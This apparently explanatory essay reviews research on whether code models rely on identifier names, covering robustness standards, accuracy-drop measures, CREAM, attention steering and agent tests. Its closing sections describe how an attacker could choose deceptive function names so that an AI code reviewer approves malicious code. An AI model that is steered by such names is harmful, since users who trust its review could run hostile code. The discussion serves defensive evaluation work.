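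The main objection to requiring the same answer after any renaming is that a model can pass by ignoring names altogether. A short script could replace every name with `func0`, `var0` and so on before the model receives the code. The model would then get identical input for every renamed version, so its answers could differ only by chance. But it would also lose the information in accurate names. The requirement even penalises the right answer to some questions, such as whether a function called `is_even` has a bug, because that answer depends on the function's name.

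Some researchers apply the strict standard to questions of this kind. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can still work out a function's name after its other identifiers have been replaced with random words. A good function name depends partly on what the function is for, so some of the loss in performance is reasonable.

A more forgiving standard requires a model to do no worse than a competent programmer. Programmers choose names for other programmers to read, and a tool that reads code as well as a good colleague is useful even if false names sometimes mislead it. This standard also avoids the problem that nearly every human reader would fail a test of strict invariance. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that renaming makes code harder for people to understand, yet they treat the same sensitivity in models as a sign that they lack understanding.

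Le, Nguyen and Nguyen come closest to applying the human standard by comparing small models with students. But the result of such a comparison depends on which programmers take part, how long they have and what tools they can use. Shen and colleagues decline to claim that models and people differ in kind, partly because their tests did not include the documentation and tools that professionals use.

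Conditional invariance requires the same answer only where the code shown settles the question, so every change of answer it counts involves an error. The type-inference test by Shen and colleagues meets this standard, and so do tests of output prediction on self-contained code. Le and colleagues recommend that tests of output prediction combine new inputs with systematic renaming, and they released ClassEval-Obf, a collection of classes with the names changed, for this purpose. Both steps make it harder for a model to answer from memory. However, a test that used only neutral names would not show whether a model follows the code when a name contradicts it.

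Conditional invariance is hard to apply because someone has to decide which questions can be answered from the code alone. Running the program is enough to find its output on a given input. Other questions need analysis, and Shen and colleagues selected their variables with an automatic filter that no person independently checked. Even when the code alone is enough to answer a question, a reader with ten seconds and 200 lines of code may sensibly guess from the function's name.

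The last standard is that a model's confidence should fall when helpful cues disappear or conflict with other evidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. This standard covers both the hurried reader and the question that the code leaves open, and users can tell when to check an answer if a model meets it. Shen and colleagues come close to this standard by asking whether models' dependence on names stays calibrated as the names become unreliable, but their tests score the models' answers and not their confidence.

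A model could meet a loose version of this standard by hedging every answer. A model that has correctly traced `find_max` and got 6 also has little reason to become less sure because the name is false. Confidence is hard to measure too, because the percentage a model reports may differ from the probability it assigns to its own words.

When the code settles a question, it seems right to require that a model's answer stay the same if names and comments change, provided the model has enough room to work out the answer. When the code leaves the question open, calibrated confidence is a better requirement, because the answer may reasonably change. Comparing a model with programmers can show whether it would be useful, but a wrong answer is still wrong if programmers make the same mistake.

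### The right response in each case

| Question | Apt names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the code, such as what a function returns for [1, 2, 3] | Answer from the code, using the name as a check | Give the same answer | Follow the code and report the mismatch |
| Left open by the code, such as what a function is for | Use the names, and make clear that the answer depends on them | Describe the behaviour and say that the purpose is unclear | Report any conflict with the code and avoid a confident guess |

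A good answer would be that `find_max([1, 2, 3])` returns 6 because the function adds up the numbers, despite its name. A bare "6" is also correct, and a test shouldn't penalise it if the prompt asks only for the output. But in a code review, the model should point out the name, because it could mislead the next reader.

A test that rewards a model for reporting mismatches must also penalise false reports, or a model could score well by reporting a mismatch in every function. The false alarms in the experiment by Ulfat and colleagues show that this risk is real. Every such test should therefore include functions with accurate names.

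The bottom-right cell needs an exception. Suppose an experimenter takes a function that multiplies a room's length by its width and renames it `tax_due(price, tax_rate)`. Nothing in the code conflicts with the new names, so a model that describes a tax calculation has given as good an answer as anyone could. A fair test would leave out cases like this.

Shen and colleagues took their misleading names from randomly chosen, unrelated functions, without checking whether any of the names happened to fit. Few functions are as short as this one, so such accidents are probably rare. But the researchers can't tell how many of the models' mistakes were excusable because the name fit.

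### What to measure besides the drop in accuracy

The usual measure is the drop in accuracy, which is the percentage of right answers with the original names minus the percentage with the new ones. It is easy to understand, but it can hide many changed answers, because those that go from wrong to right offset those that go from right to wrong.

In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's results for Gemini 3 on CRUXEval, the change in score understates how many outcomes changed after renaming. The model was right on 76.8 per cent of the programs with their original names and 66.2 per cent after renaming, a drop of less than 11 points. It solved 14.4 per cent of the programs only after renaming, so it must have gone from right to wrong on about 25 per cent. Renaming therefore changed the outcome for roughly 39 per cent of the programs. For GPT-5.2, whose score rose from 86 to 87 per cent, the same calculation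 gives 3.6 per cent gained and 2.6 per cent lost. Some of these changes may be due to chance, which researchers could estimate by asking the original questions twice.

These results also conflict with the renaming test by Spiess and colleagues on the same programs, in which GPT-5.2 lost 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro less than one. Unlike Spiess and colleagues, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`, told most models when an answer was wrong and let them try up to five times, with a limit of five minutes. These differences don't obviously explain why the order of the two models reversed, so a drop measured in a single study is weak evidence about a model.

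The largest drops that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report, of up to 70 points, need even more caution. They come from unrolling loops, which means moving the last one or two rounds of a loop into separate lines after it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 fell from 97 and 100 per cent on the original contest programs to between 29 and 30 per cent. The percentages appear to count every program in the collection, including those without a suitable loop, so much of that fall may only reflect how few programs the researchers could rewrite. Nearly every program has a name to replace, so the renaming results should be much less affected.

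Spiess and colleagues use a more demanding measure, the share of programs for which a model predicts the right output on *every* input tested:

```text
share right on all inputs
    = (1/|P|) × Σ [ c(p,1) × c(p,2) × … × c(p,n) ]
```

Here |*P*| is the number of programs, and the sum runs over all of them. The value of *c*(*p*, *i*) is 1 if the model is right about program *p* on input *i*, and 0 if it is wrong. A single mistake on a program makes its product 0.

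On ten new inputs for each of 684 programs, Gemini 3 Pro got all ten right for 97 per cent of the programs, GPT-5 Nano for 83 per cent and GPT-5.2 for 56 per cent. GPT-5.2 was right on about 80 per cent of the individual inputs. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got all ten right for only about 10 per cent of the programs (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.1). Its mistakes were therefore concentrated in certain programs, and it handled many others reliably.

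This test kept the names the same, so it doesn't measure reliance on them. But researchers could adapt the formula by keeping the input fixed and letting *i* stand for different sets of names. It would then give the share of programs that a model gets right with every set of names. Adding more sets can only lower that share or leave it unchanged, so two studies' results are comparable only if both use the same number of sets.

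A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. If a function named `find_max` actually adds its inputs, a model that relies on the name will still correctly predict that `find_max([0, 0, 5])` returns 5, because 5 is both the sum and the largest number. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the explanations behind models' correct answers on contest programs, without knowing which model had written them. The experts found flawed reasoning behind 55 per cent of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, a small model, and 0.2 per cent of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

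### Two models that lose the same number of points

The pull of a misleading name is the tendency of a model's wrong answers to match what the name suggests. To measure it for a function called `find_max` that returns a sum, a researcher can count how often the model gives the maximum instead, using inputs where the two differ. Some of these answers will occur by chance, so the researcher should subtract the number that occur when the same function has neutral names.

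In this invented example, two models answer 100 questions about functions like `find_max`.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with original names | 90 | 90 |
| Right with neutral names | 88 | 72 |
| Right with misleading names | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers that match the misleading name | 15 | 2 |

Both models lose 20 points with misleading names. Model A does almost as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so it can evidently work out most of these functions from the code. Its main problem is that it relies on misleading names. Half of the 30 mistakes it makes with them are the answers those names suggest.

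Model B loses nearly as much accuracy with neutral names as with misleading ones, and only 2 of its 30 mistakes match what the false name suggests, which could easily be chance. It may have needed the original names to keep track of the code, or the new text may have confused it. Letting Model B trace the program at greater length might help, while Model A needs to give the code more weight when the name conflicts with it.

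The difference also matters to anyone who relies on these models. Asking Model B the same question twice may expose a mistake, because its wrong answers follow no clear pattern and might differ, while Model A is likely to repeat its wrong answer. A hostile author could also choose names that lead Model A to a particular wrong answer.

### The price of ignoring names

Training a model to rely less on names also makes it use accurate names less. Shen and colleagues trained small models to summarise functions from three sets of examples, with original names, neutral names, or equal numbers of each. The table shows CodeT5's results, scored by word overlap with a human summary.

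| Names in the training examples | Tested on original names | Tested on neutral names | Tested on misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Neutral | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Half of each | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

Training on neutral names raised CodeT5's score on misleading code by 3.3 points and lowered its score on ordinary code by 1.8. Whether this improves the model overall depends on how common misleading code is. If all code had either its original names or misleading ones, training on neutral names would raise the average score only if more than about 35 per cent of the code were misleading. For the other two models in the experiment, CodeBERT and a small DeepSeek model, the thresholds are about 20 and 29 per cent.

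Wang and colleagues found that about 4 per cent of method names fit poorly, which suggests that well-maintained software is far below those levels. Training a model to disregard names would do more harm than good for everyday summaries.

The mixed examples offered a better trade-off. They gave CodeT5 all of the improvement on neutral names without making it worse on ordinary code, though they helped much less with misleading names. This makes sense, because a model trained on neutral names learns to work without helpful names but is never trained to choose between a name and the code when they conflict. Shen and colleagues did not train any model on misleading names. Word overlap is a crude measure of a summary's quality, so these small differences are better evidence that a trade-off exists than of its exact size.

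### Separating helpful from harmful effects of names

Gao and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of names while reducing the harm. In one of their examples, a model correctly proposes the name "sort" for a function that sorts a list called `arr`. When they rename the list `f`, the model proposes "open" instead. They suggest this is because `f` often stood for a file in the training examples of functions that open files.

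Gao and colleagues distinguish three routes from the program to the model's answer. The model can use the code without its names, combine the names with the code, or go straight from the names to an answer. They treat the first two routes as helpful and the third as misleading.

Their method, CREAM, runs the same network on three versions of the input, one with only the code's structure, one with only the names, and one with both. Each run gives a score to every possible answer. During training, CREAM learns from the combined scores and also from the separate scores for the structure and the names. When it answers a new question, it reduces the influence of the names-only scores:

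```text
final score = structure-only score + combined score
              + (1 − α) × names-only score
```

If α is 0, the names-only score counts in full, and if α is 1, it doesn't count at all. Suppose the three runs give these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Proposed name | Structure only | Both | Names only | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 8.4 |
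| open | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.4 |

With the names-only score at full weight, "open" wins by 10 to 9. With α at 0.6, "sort" wins.

CREAM raised CodeBERT's average score for naming functions in renamed code from 17.9 to 26.1, while its score on ordinary code fell from 40.8 to 40.5. In defect detection, CodeBERT's accuracy rose from 57.2 to 62.0 per cent on renamed code and from 63.5 to 64.1 per cent on ordinary code. The method therefore reduced the damage from renaming with little or no loss on ordinary code, at least in these older, small models.

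As α rose to 1, scores on renamed code kept improving, but scores on ordinary code peaked at an α of around 0.6 and then fell. So the direct route from names to answers is partly useful, because discarding all of it made the models worse at reading ordinary programs than discarding some of it. One would expect this if most names are accurate.

The combined route can also mislead. The name `find_max` can make a reader mistake an addition for a comparison, and CREAM's formula doesn't correct such mistakes.

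### What warnings and attention steering recover

If a model does better after a warning or another change that involves no further training, it must already have had some ability that it wasn't using.

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of warning with larger models. In one, the prompt included examples of renamed code with correct answers. In the other, it told the model that someone might have altered the names and instructed it to replace them with neutral ones before answering. Scores with the original names changed little, and several scores with misleading names improved. But even the best prompts did not fully make up for the misleading names. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 12.8 with misleading names and no warning, and their best score with a warning was still below the 15.0 they had reached with neutral names.

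A model that faithfully replaced the misleading names and was no longer affected by them should have scored as high as it did on code with neutral names. The false names still seem to have had some influence, perhaps because the model had to read them to replace them. A separate program could replace them before the model received the code, so they would never appear in its input.

A more direct intervention changes the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, use an outside tool to find the parts of a program that both depend on the input and affect the output. Their method, CodeSteer, then shifts attention towards those parts while the model writes its answer:

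```text
new attention ∝ old attention × (relevance + ε)^β
```

The number β sets the strength of the shift, and ε is a small constant that keeps attention to other tokens above zero. Without retraining the model, CodeSteer applies the change to about a quarter of the attention heads, the units that distribute attention, in some of the network's later layers.

In one test, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether statements about the results of Java functions were true or false. It was right 76.5 per cent of the time on the original code, 40.2 per cent after renaming, and 78.3 per cent on renamed code with steering. On a second collection, the figures were 83.1, 74.5 and 85.5 per cent.

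Telling the model in the prompt which parts mattered was less reliable than steering. Across four kinds of rewriting, including renaming, the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the first collection from 64.0 to 73.0 per cent, while steering raised it to 77.4. The prompt lowered a DeepSeek model's score from 68.3 to 65.9.

The recovery after renaming is impressive, but it doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B could already read renamed code well, because the outside tool helped by picking out the relevant lines. Rong and colleagues also compare the steered model on renamed code with the unsteered model on original code. If steering also improved its reading of the original code, some of the gap between original and renamed code would remain. A score of 40.2 per cent is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that something besides lost understanding, such as answers in an unusable form, contributed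 to the fall.

The model seems to have already been able to do much of the necessary calculation, but it often failed to apply it to the right lines. That is a flaw, though a different one from being unable to follow the code. The experiment provides less evidence about false names, because the renaming that Rong and colleagues illustrate uses meaningless, similar-looking names such as `m_00lI1`.

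Steering also helped with only some kinds of rewriting. In a smaller test, it made no useful difference when the researchers reversed a condition and swapped its two branches, or replaced simple arithmetic with an equivalent but more complicated formula. In those cases, the model presumably looked at the right line but still misread it.

### Agents that can run the code

Whether the code settles a question depends on how much of it the reader can see. An agent with access to the whole project can look up what `round_for_invoice` does. It can also run `find_max`, so a wrong answer about that function's output is very hard to excuse. Conditional invariance therefore applies to more questions for an agent than for a model that sees only a snippet.

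Drăgoi tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 25 programming tasks from two Java projects. A language model suggested new names, and a tool applied them consistently, changing about 900 identifiers per task. Each agent attempted each version ten times. After renaming, Claude Code's average score rose by 2.6 points and Codex's fell by 0.3, but neither change was statistically significant. Scores also varied between identical runs, with an average standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

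Drăgoi concludes that agents are probably robust in practice, and suggests that reading files and running tests lets them correct their mistakes. That is plausible, but this experiment was a lenient test of reliance on names. The new names were apt synonyms, so the agents lost little information and were not misled. The score was the share of the project's tests that passed, and many of those tests check features that already worked. An agent could therefore misunderstand the task and still score highly, as long as its code compiled. Drăgoi suggests that names designed to confuse the agents might have a greater effect.

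A stronger test would plant a few false names in a project and record what the agent does before relying on them. Opening the definition or running the function on a well-chosen input would count in the agent's favour. The test should also record how long the agent spends checking, since an agent that checked every name in a large project would be very slow.

Running code shows only what happens on the inputs that the agent tries, and a function called `save_backup` might send files to a stranger only on certain dates. It also doesn't show what the programmer wanted, so if `is_even` doesn't do what its name says, an agent can't tell from running it whether to change the name or the body.

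### Security review and documentation

The standard should be stricter for security review than for documentation, because mistakes do more harm and whoever wrote the code may be trying to deceive the reader. *NameTrap* recommends that coding agents treat names in other people's code as untrusted input rather than as a specification.

Someone writing documentation needs the names, since "multiplies two numbers" is an accurate but almost useless description of `tax_due`. A suitable test would use mostly ordinary code, include some mismatches between names and behavior of the kind programmers leave by accident, and score both the model's descriptions and its reports of mismatches. An occasional error is tolerable if the model makes clear which statements depend on names alone.

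A robustness test for security review should measure the share of functions that a model judges correctly under *every* set of names in the test, including sets chosen to deceive it. This is a better guide than average performance on ordinary code, because an attacker will look for the names most likely to mislead the model. Pull also matters more in security review. Models A and B both lose 20 points, but Model A is the more dangerous reviewer, because an attacker can steer its mistakes.

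Even under a stricter standard, a security reviewer should use names, because they may be the only visible sign of a mistake like the swapped values in the call to `getUser`. A model could review the code twice, once with its original names and once with neutral ones. If it approves `save_backup` but objects to the same function when it is named `func0`, a person should read the function before anyone runs it.
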